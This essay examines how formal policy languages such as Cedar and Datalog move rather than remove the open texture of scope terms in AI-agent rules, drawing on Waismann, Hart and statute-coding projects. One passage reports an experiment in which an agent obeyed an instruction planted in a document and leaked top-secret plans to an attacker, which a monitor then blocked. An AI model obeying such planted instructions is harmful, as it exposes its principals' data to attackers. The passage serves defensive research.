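# Why formal policy languages relocate rather than remove open texture

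## What is open texture, and what does a formal policy language do with a scope rule?

General words have open texture, meaning that however carefully people define them, a case may arise that neither the definition nor past usage settles. The term comes from the philosophy of language, and legal theorists adopted it to explain why judges still have to decide what a statute covers after the legislature has drafted it. People who run AI agents face a version of the same problem. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling tools, for example to read a file, send an email or pay a refund. Its instructions usually contain scope terms, which are words that fix what the agent may touch or do, such as "confidential" in "do not share confidential data".

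Some operators would rather not leave the model to interpret a word like "confidential". They write the restriction in a formal policy language, a notation exact enough for a program to compute whether a requested action is allowed, and enforce the result with software outside the model. This may settle what "confidential" covers, or it may only pass the question to the people who choose the categories, label the data and design the tools. The answer depends on what open texture is and what a formal rule computes.

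### Waismann's open texture

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher of the Vienna Circle, introduced the term "open texture" in a 1945 paper on verifiability. Members of the Circle had held that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it, and Waismann wanted to show that most statements about the physical world cannot be conclusively verified. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, goes to look, sees the animal and strokes it until it purrs. If the animal later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying, it might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and past use of the word "cat" does not settle which.

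Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*. Settling the question therefore requires a decision about the word, because examining *a* more closely would not help.

Open texture is easy to confuse with ambiguity and vagueness. An ambiguous expression has two or more separate meanings. For example, "delete the table" may refer to a table in a database or one in a document, and whoever gave the instruction can resolve this by saying which they meant. A vague word, such as "heap", "pink" or "tall", has a single meaning without a sharp boundary. People can resolve vagueness, at least for practical purposes, by stipulating a boundary. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man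 tall if and only if he measures at least 1.835 metres.

Open texture survives that treatment because nobody knows in advance where the gap lies. Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother" in his dictionary of philosophy. The word was never vague in ordinary use, but speakers assumed that the woman who produces the ovum, the woman who carries the foetus and, usually, the woman who rears the child are the same person. Once technology separates these roles, the word's established use doesn't settle which of them is the real mother. Speakers can decide the new case or coin finer terms such as "gestational mother", but as Shapiro and Roberts point out, the repaired vocabulary may still contain gaps of its own.

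Waismann thought that even scientific terms had open texture. Gold was precisely defined by its spectral lines, yet he could imagine a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also emitted a new sort of radiation. Philosophers who follow Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke would dispute this example because they think "gold" refers to a natural kind and scientific progress will settle the odd cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics. Even if the objection is right about gold, it is little help to anyone drafting instructions for an agent, because scientists won't discover the true extension of "confidential" or "external". People made these categories for their own purposes, as they did "car" and "house", and Shapiro and Roberts find it intuitively correct that words of that sort have open texture.

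Waismann thought mathematical concepts were an exception to open texture. He argued that giving the three sides of a triangle describes it completely. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, calls this "not quite right". In a space of variable curvature, it is unclear which lines are straight, and so what counts as a triangle. For centuries mathematicians proved theorems about polyhedra without settling whether a solid shaped like a picture frame was one, and the question became pressing only when such solids threatened a theorem of Euler's. "Computable" had similar gaps in the early 1930s. Both concepts were later given rigorous definitions, after which no open texture appears to remain. So some concepts do lose their open texture, most convincingly when the definition itself specifies the objects they apply to. The symbols of a formal policy language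 likewise mean exactly what its definition assigns to them, so it is reasonable to start with the hope that formalizing a scope term will remove its open texture.

### Hart's core and penumbra

The legal version of the problem starts from a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the English legal philosopher Hart (1958) observed that the rule plainly excludes an ordinary car, but asked whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He argued that a general word needs a core of settled cases if people are to communicate by rules at all, and that around this core lies a penumbra of cases where the word neither obviously applies nor obviously fails to apply. Somebody has to take responsibility for deciding these cases, because a toy car does not come already classified as a vehicle or not.

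Hart's account of how this can go wrong bears closely on formalization. A judge might think of a standard vehicle, pick out three features (it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself), and treat them as necessary and sufficient in every context. An electric toy car would then count as a vehicle, while bicycles and aeroplanes would not. Hart denied that logic produced this result, though it looks as if it did. A conclusion follows logically only after someone has interpreted the term, and "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars". The judge made a choice when selecting the three features, and everything after that was mechanical.

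Fuller, a Harvard legal theorist, replied that a rule's purpose matters even in the core. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked whether the rule would bar a working army truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, although a truck is plainly a vehicle. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, argues that Fuller had little objection to the penumbra and was attacking the idea that language alone could fix the core.

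Hart adopted the phrase "open texture" only in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he credited Waismann and came to treat the openness as partly an advantage. It is disputed whether the two men were describing the same phenomenon. Thornton (2023) argues in *Closing In on Open Texture* that they were not, and that Hart's notion is closer to ordinary vagueness in law than to Waismann's "possibility of vagueness". This argument has some merit, since a park authority could have foreseen roller skates and listed them, while nobody could have listed Waismann's gigantic cat. For someone writing rules for an agent, though, both are cases that the rule's author never settled, so "open texture" can cover both.

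### One request through the reference monitor

Formal rules for an agent are usually enforced by a reference monitor, a component outside the model that sits between the agent and its tools. It checks every requested action against the policy, then allows or blocks it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made one generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request before any tool runs. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed.

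A refund tool supplies a convenient example. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* starts from two requirements in English: only the user John may process refunds, and refunds may be for $500 or less. With the long identifiers shortened, the Cedar rule is this:

```
permit (
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
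  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) divide every rule into an effect, a scope and optional conditions. The effect here is `permit`; the only alternative is `forbid`. The scope, in round brackets, limits the requests to which the rule applies. Its first line requires the principal, meaning whoever makes the request, to be a user who has logged in through OAuth, a common standard for granting access. The second line names the one action the rule covers, and the third names the resource, here the gateway that leads to the refund tool. The conditions follow `when`, and the symbol `&&` means "and". They require the user to have a username on record, the username to be John, and the amount in the request to be under 500.

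Suppose John has logged in and the agent, acting under his identity, calls the refund tool with an amount of 320. The gateway holds the call and turns it into a request with four parts: the principal is John's user record, the action is `process_refund`, the resource is the refund gateway, and the context contains the number 320. All three lines of the scope match and all three conditions are true, so a permit rule applies. No forbid rule does, so the gateway lets the call through to the tool. If the agent had asked for 620, the last condition would have been false, and the gateway would have refused the refund because no other rule permits it.

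AWS explains that each tool becomes an action, and that the context of an ordinary request holds only the input parameters listed in the tool's declaration. The monitor in this example therefore has the refund amount, but no access to the customer's complaint or anything else in the conversation that led the model to offer a refund.

The example also contains a small discrepancy. The English requirement allows a refund of exactly $500, but the rule blocks it because `< 500` excludes 500. Elsewhere in its documentation, AWS pairs the same condition with the wording "less than $500", which matches. The discrepancy is a simple mistake unrelated to open texture, but it shows that exactness here means the monitor will apply the condition as written every time, even at $500, the one value where the condition and the requirement differ.

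### What the notation guarantees

When several rules bear on one request, Cedar combines them by a fixed procedure. The authorizer, the program that computes the decision, takes three inputs: the set of rules, the request, and a store of entities, which are the records that stand for users, groups, files and other items. It turns each rule into a single true-or-false expression, joining the scope and the conditions with "and", and collects the rules that come out true. The decision follows from this collection:

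Allow, if it contains no forbid rule and at least one permit rule; otherwise Deny.

Cutler and colleagues illustrate the procedure with TinyTodo, an invented application for shared task lists. One of its rules permits any user to create a list, and another forbids interns from creating one. When an intern called Aaron tries to create a list, both rules apply. The authorizer denies the request because a forbid always overrides a permit, so conflicts between the two kinds of rule always have a definite outcome.

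Cutler and colleagues designed the authorizer to always terminate and to be deterministic, so the same request, entities and rules always yield the same decision, in whatever order it takes the rules. A model reading an English instruction does not guarantee this. Cutler and colleagues also modelled the language in Lean, software for writing proofs that a computer can check, and proved, among other things, that no request succeeds unless some permit rule applies to it. Trying to prove such properties exposed several bugs in the design.

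Rule writers can also check a set of rules before any agent runs under it. A validator compares the rules with a schema, which declares the kinds of entity that exist and their attributes, and flags a misspelt attribute or a condition that can never be true. For deeper questions, Cedar translates the rules into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make a logical formula true. In one demonstration, Cutler and colleagues rewrote part of the TinyTodo policy and checked whether the new version was equivalent to the old. The analysis produced a counterexample in which Aaron could view the lists he owned under the old rules but not under the new ones. Translating and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* offers operators similar checks, which pick out rules that permit too much, permit too little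 or contain conditions that no request could satisfy.

These substantial benefits all concern relations among symbols. Cedar treats two entity references as equal only if they are literally identical, so two entities with the same attributes but different identifiers count as different. The authorizer looks up a file's record and compares the values there with the values in the rule, without opening the file to see what is in it.

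Missing values show how much the decision depends on those records. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the authorizer ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation. Suppose a forbid rule blocks the emailing of any file whose label equals "confidential", but one file's record has no label. The forbid rule produces an error and is ignored, so if a broader rule permits emailing files, the file can be sent. If the schema lists the label as optional, the validator rejects any rule that reads the label without first checking that it exists, which prompts the rule's author to decide how to treat unlabelled files. However, the validator's guarantee assumes that the records conform to the schema, and even a record that conforms may carry the wrong label.

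The application that uses Cedar has to supply those records by mapping its own data to entities. For some attributes this is trivial. TinyTodo sets a list's owner to the user who created it, at the moment of creation, and it is hard to think of a case where that would leave room for doubt. But creating a file does not settle whether it is "confidential", so somebody has to decide whether that label applies. Hart wrote of the courtroom that "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled", and Cedar's authorizer can begin its work only after the labels are attached.

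## Where does the judgment go when a scope term becomes a rule?

Other formal policy languages depend on labels just as Cedar does, and a single formula describes the dependence. Let x be a real situation, such as a particular file that an agent is about to send to a particular person. The decision d is then

d = R(c₁(x), …, cₖ(x)).

Each c is a classification step, in which a person or program assigns a symbol to some part of the situation, such as a label to the file or a domain name to the recipient's address. R is the formal rule, which takes these symbols and returns "allow" or "deny". Most modern access control fits this pattern. In guidance for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) describe a method that checks recorded attributes of the user, object, operation and sometimes the surroundings against a policy.

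Sceptics about formalization mainly argue that, although R is exact, somebody still has to interpret the English in the classification steps and in choosing R over rival rules that could equally be said to express the instruction.

Suppose every classification step gives two files, x and y, the same label, so that cᵢ(x) = cᵢ(y) for every i. R must then return the same decision for both, however much they differ in other ways. If the policy's purpose requires the agent to send x and withhold y, no choice of R can get both right. Only a further classification step or a finer set of labels can separate them, so the classification steps have to draw every distinction the policy needs before R runs.

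This isn't a problem for the refund rule, because a tool call for 320 dollars already contains the number 320. Other terms are harder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of "do not share sensitive data", where "sensitive" depends on context and can't be expressed in formal policy languages. It still recommends translating such instructions into formal rules, so that a deterministic reference monitor enforces them instead of the model. These positions are consistent because the monitor only takes over enforcement, and whoever supplies the predicate for "sensitive" has to interpret the word.

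### One instruction, three translations

In an invented example, a company called Norwood tells its agent, "Do not send confidential customer information outside the company." Three engineers each translate the instruction into a rule a machine can enforce.

One of them writes a Cedar rule based on a file label and the domain of the recipient's address. A broader rule, not shown here, permits all other uses of the tool.

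```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_file",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.label == "customer-confidential" &&
  context.recipient_domain != "norwood.example"
};
```

Another engineer uses the tool schema, the declared list of the agent's tools with the arguments each accepts. The agent can send files only through a tool whose recipient argument accepts nothing but addresses from the company address book:

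```
send_file(
  file:      any file,
  recipient: one of [a.ortiz@norwood.example, ...]
)
```

The last builds an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, and attaches a rule to it:

```
CustomerInformation = Record that is about some Customer
Insider             = Person whose employer is Norwood

Deny if the file is in CustomerInformation
     and the recipient is not in Insider
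```

All three readings are defensible, but they keep different parts of the sentence. The Cedar rule merges "confidential" and "customer information" into one label. The tool schema drops both terms because the agent cannot send any file outside. The ontology drops "confidential" because its author assumed that all customer information is confidential.

The agent then receives three requests. A sales manager wants to give an outside analyst a table of purchases with the customers' names removed. The marketing department wants to send a trade magazine a testimonial that a customer wrote for Norwood's public website. A support manager wants to send a customer's account history to a contractor who works for another firm but has a Norwood email address.

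| Request | Cedar rule over labels | Tool schema | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymized sales table, to an outside analyst | Deny. Months earlier, an engineer wrote an export job that copies the customer database's label onto every table. | Deny. The schema's designer excluded all outside recipients before the agent went into service. | Allow. The ontology's author defined customer information by a link to a customer, and the export job removes those links. |
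| Published testimonial, to a trade magazine | Allow. A marketing employee labelled the file "public" on the day it went online. | Deny. The designer's exclusion of outside recipients applies whatever the file contains. | Deny. The ontology's author made no exception for published records. |
| Account history, to a contractor with a company address | Allow. An IT administrator issued the address when the contractor started work. | Allow. Issuing the address also added it to the address book. | Deny. A personnel clerk had recorded another firm as the contractor's employer. |

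No request gets the same decision from all three translations. An invented example can't show how often this happens in practice, but it does show who decides. People made every choice in the table before the request it settled, and some of them were considering a different question. The IT administrator was deciding whether a contractor needed email, and nobody had asked her whether he counted as "outside the company" for the purposes of customer data.

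The translations also leave some doubts about the original instruction unresolved. If one row of the sales table records a purchase by the only hospital in a small town, the analyst can identify the customer without a name, yet the ontology still permits the table's release. Whether the contractor counts as an outsider may depend on whether he has signed a confidentiality agreement, which none of the three translations records.

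### Where the judgment lands

The confidentiality agreement is missing because the chosen vocabulary has no term for it, and a rule cannot depend on a fact that its notation cannot express. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* about the systems they survey, where the available predicates and observations determine which requirements a check can express. Hu and colleagues add that attributes often vary between organizations, so people who want common rules must first agree on a list of attributes or map one organization's terms onto another's.

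An operator also has to choose the vocabulary before checking the translation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a natural test of correctness, that the English source N and the formal policy P should authorize the same actions in every state the system can reach. But the paper notes that this test is well defined only once somebody has supplied named predicates and their interpretations, including what counts as sensitive. The operator therefore can't use the test to choose the predicates or decide what they mean.

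The definition of each predicate is another place where somebody has to choose. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that enforces rules in Datalog, a language in which a program derives new facts from recorded ones. One of their rules closely resembles Norwood's instruction:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
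```

It blocks an action *a* if the action sends information outside, has been influenced by untrusted input, and carries sensitive data. Two more rules define `HasSecret`. An event has a secret if it is a sensitive input or depends on another event that has a secret. This definition is sensible, but it also decides the case of the sales table. The table depends on the customer database, so it would count as having a secret however thoroughly Norwood anonymized it.

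Norwood would need an exception to release such tables. Security engineers call this declassification, where the policy permits a specified release of restricted data. Somebody then has to decide how much anonymization is enough, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes authorizing such exceptions securely as a longstanding challenge.

The choice of R can greatly affect how many tasks an agent completes. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies with the same security aim on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how well agents do their tasks and resist malicious instructions planted in their data. One was their own FORGE policy, which tracks what influenced each action, and the other was an information-flow policy. The two stopped attacks about equally well. When there was no attack, agents completed 62.5% of tasks under the FORGE policy, 33.2% under the information-flow policy,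 and 83.7% with neither. Both policies are exact, so exactness doesn't help an operator choose between them.

People who translate policies by hand also differ. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) cites an exercise in which two annotators independently coded the same policy sentences. Their agreement on the type of rule was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. This high score suggests that most sentences leave little doubt about the type of rule needed. But the type is only one part of a rule, and the paper adds that even careful annotators rarely write the same rules word for word. Some of those differences will be harmless, since two differently worded rules can permit the same actions.

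Much of the remaining judgment goes into assigning labels. A rule in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) stops an agent from emailing data whose privacy attribute is "PERSONAL" and whose sensitivity attribute is "HIGH", so somebody has to decide what counts as high. This is often not the person who gave the agent its instructions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares permission systems for agents, finds that in systems with security labels, users often label their own query but not external data or tools. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its announcement of *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* that confidence in access decisions depends on the accuracy, integrity and timely availability of attributes. Accuracy is straightforward to check for a job title, but there may be no agreed fact against which to check "HIGH".

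The boundaries of the tools settle what counts as sending. Norwood's recipient list governs one tool, and if the agent can also save files to a folder that a supplier can open, it can disclose customer information without "sending" anything. Zhou and Zhang express the general requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Here P is the approved policy and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those controls allow to happen, and α is a mapping that redescribes these effects in the policy's terms. The condition holds if P permits every effect so described. The mapping α does the same job as the classification steps in Norwood's rules. Zhou and Zhang note that in some restricted languages a program can check the condition, if α covers everything a tool may actually touch. If a tool starts forwarding its data to an external service, α has to change, even though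 the tool's name and arguments stay the same.

Defaults are easy to overlook because no word in "Do not send confidential customer information outside the company" specifies them. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so under the rule with `HasSecret` an unlabelled customer file can leave the company, as it could under Cedar. Palumbo and colleagues give another rule that denies a protected call when the records contain no approval for it, so a missing record blocks the action. Missing information can therefore allow or block an action, depending on how the rule's author phrased the condition. If the rules derive neither "allow" nor "deny", the outcome depends on a default the operator set.

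### Why definitions call for further definitions

Norwood could try to remove the doubt by defining its terms more precisely. It might say that someone is outside the company if he is neither an employee nor bound by a confidentiality agreement with Norwood. This settles the status of most contractors, but not of one whose agreement expired last week or one whose agency signed on his behalf. If Norwood defines an anonymized table as one from which nobody could reasonably identify a customer, the doubt moves to the word "reasonably".

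Hart gave the general reason in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Canons of interpretation can reduce uncertainty about a rule but cannot eliminate it, because they are themselves general rules about the use of language, and their general terms also need interpreting. In practice, according to Caputo (2024) in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, legal codes risk growing without end because each definition and exception requires its own definitions and exceptions.

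*How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (Licato, 2021) illustrates this process with a fictional guard robot. A homeowners' association tells the robot "No vehicles in the park", and it throws out a child's toy car. The association limits the rule to motorized vehicles, but that includes a motorized wheelchair, so it adds an exception for vehicles that are necessary for mobility. The robot then bans a quiet electric motorcycle, although the association made the rule because of noise complaints, and obstructs an ambulance. The association finally drops the word "vehicle" and bans motorized devices that produce sounds over 75 decibels, with "reasonable exceptions" for ethical or emergency reasons. The robot now has to apply the terms "device", "produce sounds" and "reasonable exceptions". A charity soon arrives with scooters that emit 75.1 decibels and asks for an exception.

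Licato wrote the story to make a point, so it is not evidence of how often redrafting fails. The story can also be read as showing that redrafting improved the park's rule, since the successive drafts dealt with the toy car, the wheelchair and the electric motorcycle, and the only remaining problem was a scooter at 75.1 decibels.

In practice the chain of definitions does stop, and it can end in something the system itself creates or computes. For example, the domain of an email address is the text after the "@" sign, and nobody needs a further definition to find it. Some terms may close completely in this way, as Waismann believed mathematical concepts do.

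An authority can also end the chain by making a decision that binds later cases. Caputo describes how precedents accumulate around a disputed phrase until people can place most new cases by comparing them with old ones. Norwood could keep a register of rulings on contractors and label new contractors to match. Somebody would still have to rule on a contractor unlike any in the register, but the register would make such cases rarer.

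People often stop refining a definition because they have no reason to go on. Waismann, in a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, wrote that we define gold in contrast to some other metals and probe no farther, since this "suffices for our present needs". *Metis AI* (2026) draws on Wittgenstein for the related view that a community's ongoing practice, rather than the text of a rule, fixes what the rule means in a new case. If everybody at Norwood already treats contractors as colleagues, an engineer can safely define "outside" by email domain. The definition would no longer be safe if Norwood gave an email address to, say, an auditor from a rival firm.

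Norwood could also stop in a more drastic way, by declaring that "confidential" means whatever the data's owner has stamped confidential. Whether a file counted as confidential would then be clear, as long as the stamps were legible. People could still argue that the owner should have stamped a particular file, but they would be arguing about the owner's conduct rather than the meaning of the word.

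### Three versions of the claim

The claim that formalization relocates judgment can mean several things, and the evidence may support some of them without supporting the others.

The most ambitious version of the claim is that other people have to do whatever interpretation the model no longer does, so the total stays the same. In its favour, each of the nine decisions in Norwood's table goes back to a choice that somebody made, and R cannot supply a distinction that the classification steps have missed. Formalization also raises questions that the English wording did not, such as what to do with an unlabelled file, and answering them may take up whatever effort it saves elsewhere. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which presents a framework called LogiKEy for building formal tools for law and ethics, says that the method "does not eliminate the open-texture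 challenge", though it helps experts and software to address it together. This supports only part of the claim, because it does not show that the amount of judgment never falls.

Testing the conservation claim requires a way to measure judgment. One possibility is to count the decisions on which competent people would disagree given the same facts. If the count is clearly lower after formalization, even counting the new decisions about labels, tools and defaults, the claim is false.

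A more moderate version of the thesis is that formalization removes part of the judgment and moves the rest. The best argument for this is reuse. Norwood's marketing employee labels the testimonial once, and the monitor applies that label to every later request, whereas a model working from the English instruction would have to interpret "confidential" each time and might not do so consistently. Some steps also require no interpretation, such as calculating a deadline from known dates, which is arithmetic. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formally verified law, suggests this example along with tax computations and eligibility rules, and argues that much legal practice is determinate once people have settled the facts of a case and its similarity to earlier cases. That is a large condition, because settling the similarity can be most of a judge's work.

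An experiment by Palumbo and colleagues gives the moderate version some support. They asked an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, to summarize a document containing a planted instruction to leak secrets. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. FORGE prevented the leak in every trial of all three configurations they tested. A monitor can evidently take a decision away from the model, but it is less clear that any judgment disappeared, because the files already had classifications and the recipients already had clearance levels when the agent began.

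A sharp rule also replaces the original question with a different one. *Taming Vagueness in Formal Applications*, a teaching text from the University of Texas, starts from the rule "Only rich people may invest in the Gotcha Fund". It offers several exact substitutes, including a net worth of more than $10 million, a net worth of more than $100 million, and an annual income of more than $1 million. Any of them could be what the fund's managers meant. A person worth $50 million may invest under the first condition but not the second, and a program can establish this without anyone working out whether that person is rich. Similarly, Norwood's Cedar rule tests whether the contractor's address ends in "norwood.example". That question has a definite answer, but the answer doesn't settle whether he is outside the company.

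If this is right, then in some cases nobody exercises the original judgment any more. The resulting rules are over-inclusive or under-inclusive. The ontology is both, because it stops Norwood from sharing a public testimonial but releases a table that identifies the hospital. An operator might reasonably accept such errors. Schauer reads the dispute between Hart and Fuller as partly about how formal law should be, and allows that legal systems may differ in how committed they are to formality. A bank and a small charity might likewise differ over how many mistaken refusals they would accept to make refusals predictable. To test the replacement claim, researchers would compare a rule's results with what people think its purpose requires, using cases chosen without looking at the rule.

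The conservation claim and the moderate claim cannot both be true, but replacement is compatible with either and makes both harder to test. Suppose labellers agree perfectly about which recipients have a company address. Formalization may have removed the doubt about who is "outside", or the labellers may no longer be considering that question. Researchers could find out by showing the same contractors to the same people and asking whether each contractor has a company address and whether each is "outside".

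## Which terms can be closed completely, and what did putting statutes into code show?

Programmers began turning statutes into formal rules decades before there were AI agents to restrain, so the law offers a longer record for testing the claim. A formal definition closes a term completely if people who agree on all the facts of a case never need further judgment to tell whether the term applies. Large parts of a nationality statute came close to this. But programmers who had exact measurements of a car's speed still disagreed about how many offences its driver had committed.

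### The British Nationality Act as a program

The British Nationality Act 1981 created several new classes of citizenship. In the summer of 1983, a group at Imperial College London translated much of it into the logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that they chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law yet. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months, without expert legal help. The whole Act came to about 500 rules, and the group's small computer ran about 150 of them, covering the ways of acquiring citizenship.

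The Act's first provision concerns people born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled in the country. In a simplified notation, the rule is this:

```
citizen(X) if
    born_in_uk(X),
    birth_date(X, D),
    D >= 1 January 1983,
    parent(P, X),
    citizen_or_settled(P, D).
```

The program works backwards. To show that Peter is a citizen, it finds a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions, which may be the conclusion of another rule. For example, the Act defines settlement, so the program replaces "settled" with the conditions in that definition. It continues until it reaches terms that the Act does not define.

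Sergot and colleagues list five ways their nationality program can establish a condition. It can apply another rule, look up stored data such as a list of dependent territories, or calculate whether one date falls after another. It can also ask the user, who may know facts such as a person's date of birth, or refer the question to an expert. In a sample consultation, the program traces Peter's citizenship through his father, William, and asks whether William had the right of abode on 31 December 1982 under the Immigration Act 1971. The user answers "yes", but someone had to apply a separate statute to reach that answer, and the program contains none of that reasoning.

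Some of the terms the Act leaves undefined, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English", were much harder to handle than dates and places. The group chose the simplest treatment. They assumed that such conditions hold and attached them to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, describes this as bracketing the vague concepts and leaving the user to confirm them.

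In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) left a term open in another way when they encoded parts of the Italian criminal code. The difference between robbery and snatch theft can depend on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body, and they concluded that nobody could describe this objectively. Their program therefore produces a separate possible outcome for each level of adherence. If a photograph shows a gap between a handbag and the victim's waist, the user can add a constraint that excludes some levels, but the judge still has to choose among the rest.

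Sergot and colleagues had little trouble formalizing the rest of the statute, which is the British program's most awkward result for sceptics about formalization. They found less imprecision and ambiguity than they had expected, and could usually identify the intended reading fairly easily. Vague terms appeared only at the lowest level of detail. This is good evidence that a long legal text can contain many terms that competent readers understand alike. It isn't conclusive, because the group tried the program on only a limited number of real and hypothetical people and may have missed a misreading.

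Much of the precision came from the statute's own definitions, which sometimes departed from ordinary usage. Under the Act, a man was the "father" only of his legitimate children, while a woman was the "mother" of all of hers. Because another section allowed children to become legitimate when their parents later married, the group had to replace "is a parent of" with "is a parent of on a given date" throughout the rules. The resulting term was quite precise, but it no longer had the ordinary meaning of "parent."

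To formalize the Act, the group also had to settle questions that it left open or answered awkwardly. The Act did not state when a person became a citizen, although some of its later provisions depended on the date. The group assumed that children of qualifying parents became citizens at birth. For abandoned newborns, the Act's wording pointed to the date of birth, but the group used the date they were found because nobody could be expected to know exactly when they were born.

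Abandoned newborns also caused a more serious problem. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog, like the Datalog rules discussed earlier, treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, a straightforward translation of the Act cannot prove that the infant has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the infant has none and withholds citizenship, the opposite of what the Act requires. The group avoided this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status, but only after somebody had identified both parents.

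A formal language can make gaps in a statute easier to see. Catala, a programming language for statutes, returns one kind of error when two exceptions conflict and another when no rule supplies an answer. *Closing the Loop* reports that work in Catala also uncovered a bug in the official French software for family benefits, which had departed from the legislature's intent on some fine distinctions. Home Office officials who had helped draft the British Act saw the Prolog program in January 1984 and said that executable rules could help people draft legislation. Somebody still has to fill each gap, but can do so before it affects an applicant.

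### Three translations of copyright law

One student did most of the translating in the British project, so we can't tell from it whether someone else would have written the same rules. An Australian exercise in late 2020 tested this. Three research assistants with legal training each translated four sections of the Copyright Act 1968 into Turnip, a formal language with symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The sections allow people to use copyright works without permission for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. Each coder had up to seven and a half hours and could not talk to the others.

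Turnip rules consist of atoms, which are named statements that can be true or false. On average, two coders shared 4.27% of their atoms, and no two coders shared any rules. These figures greatly exaggerate the legal disagreement because the comparison matched text, so a different name or tense made two atoms count as different. After the researchers standardized such details, the overlap rose to 39.62% for atoms and 16.85% for rules.

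In the second week, the coders met for two hours to agree on key atoms, then separately translated three other sections. This time the overlap after tidying was 84.86% for atoms and 38.72% for rules. The meeting probably helped, but it is hard to say by how much because there were only three coders and the sections had changed.

Many of the remaining differences were harmless. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two with the same effect. Others could matter in court. One coder combined "research or study" in a single atom, although an Australian court had considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study. The same section lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" have regard to when deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. One of the three coders wrote these as ordinary statements instead of obligations, and so lost the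 requirement to consider them.

The coders left terms such as "sufficient acknowledgment" open and marked them with an asterisk to tell later users that a person would have to interpret them. They could not have asked a judge to settle the meaning in advance, because Australian courts rule only when somebody's rights or duties are at stake.

An operator encoding a policy for agents could hold a similar two-hour meeting, since a shared vocabulary makes it easier to combine several people's rules. But rules can be consistent with each other and still be inaccurate. If the coders had all agreed to treat "research or study" as one atom, their translations would have overlapped more, and all three would have lost the distinction between research and study.

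### What counts as one speeding offence?

Speed limits are among the easiest legal rules to close completely. Speeding is a strict-liability offence, so drivers are liable whatever their reason for driving too fast, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre explains on its ethics blog. A program would seem to need only the speed and the limit.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes an experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti that tested this. They asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. The programmers worked separately, and each wrote a program to count violations and issue tickets using the same sensor data on a car's speed during an hour-long commute. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, adds that the programmers were computer science students and that the limit was 55 miles per hour.

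The programs issued different numbers of tickets even though they all had exact figures for the speed and the limit. Shay and her co-authors attributed this to the assumptions and legal interpretations behind the programs. Some of the variation concerned tolerance, since a program could follow the letter of the law and punish every excess, or follow its intent and overlook minor ones. In a passage reproduced by Ars Technica (2013), Shay and her co-authors also ask whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence or consecutive readings are a single offence. The programmers also had to consider whether a longer period of speeding made the offence more serious.

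A hypothetical drive shows how much these choices can matter. A sensor takes one reading per second while the driver spends four minutes at 57 miles per hour, ten seconds at 54, and then five minutes at 62.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 55 | 540 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 55 | 2 |
| The same, but ignoring any dip shorter than 30 seconds | 1 |
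| Every unbroken run of readings above 60 | 1 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 65 | 0 |

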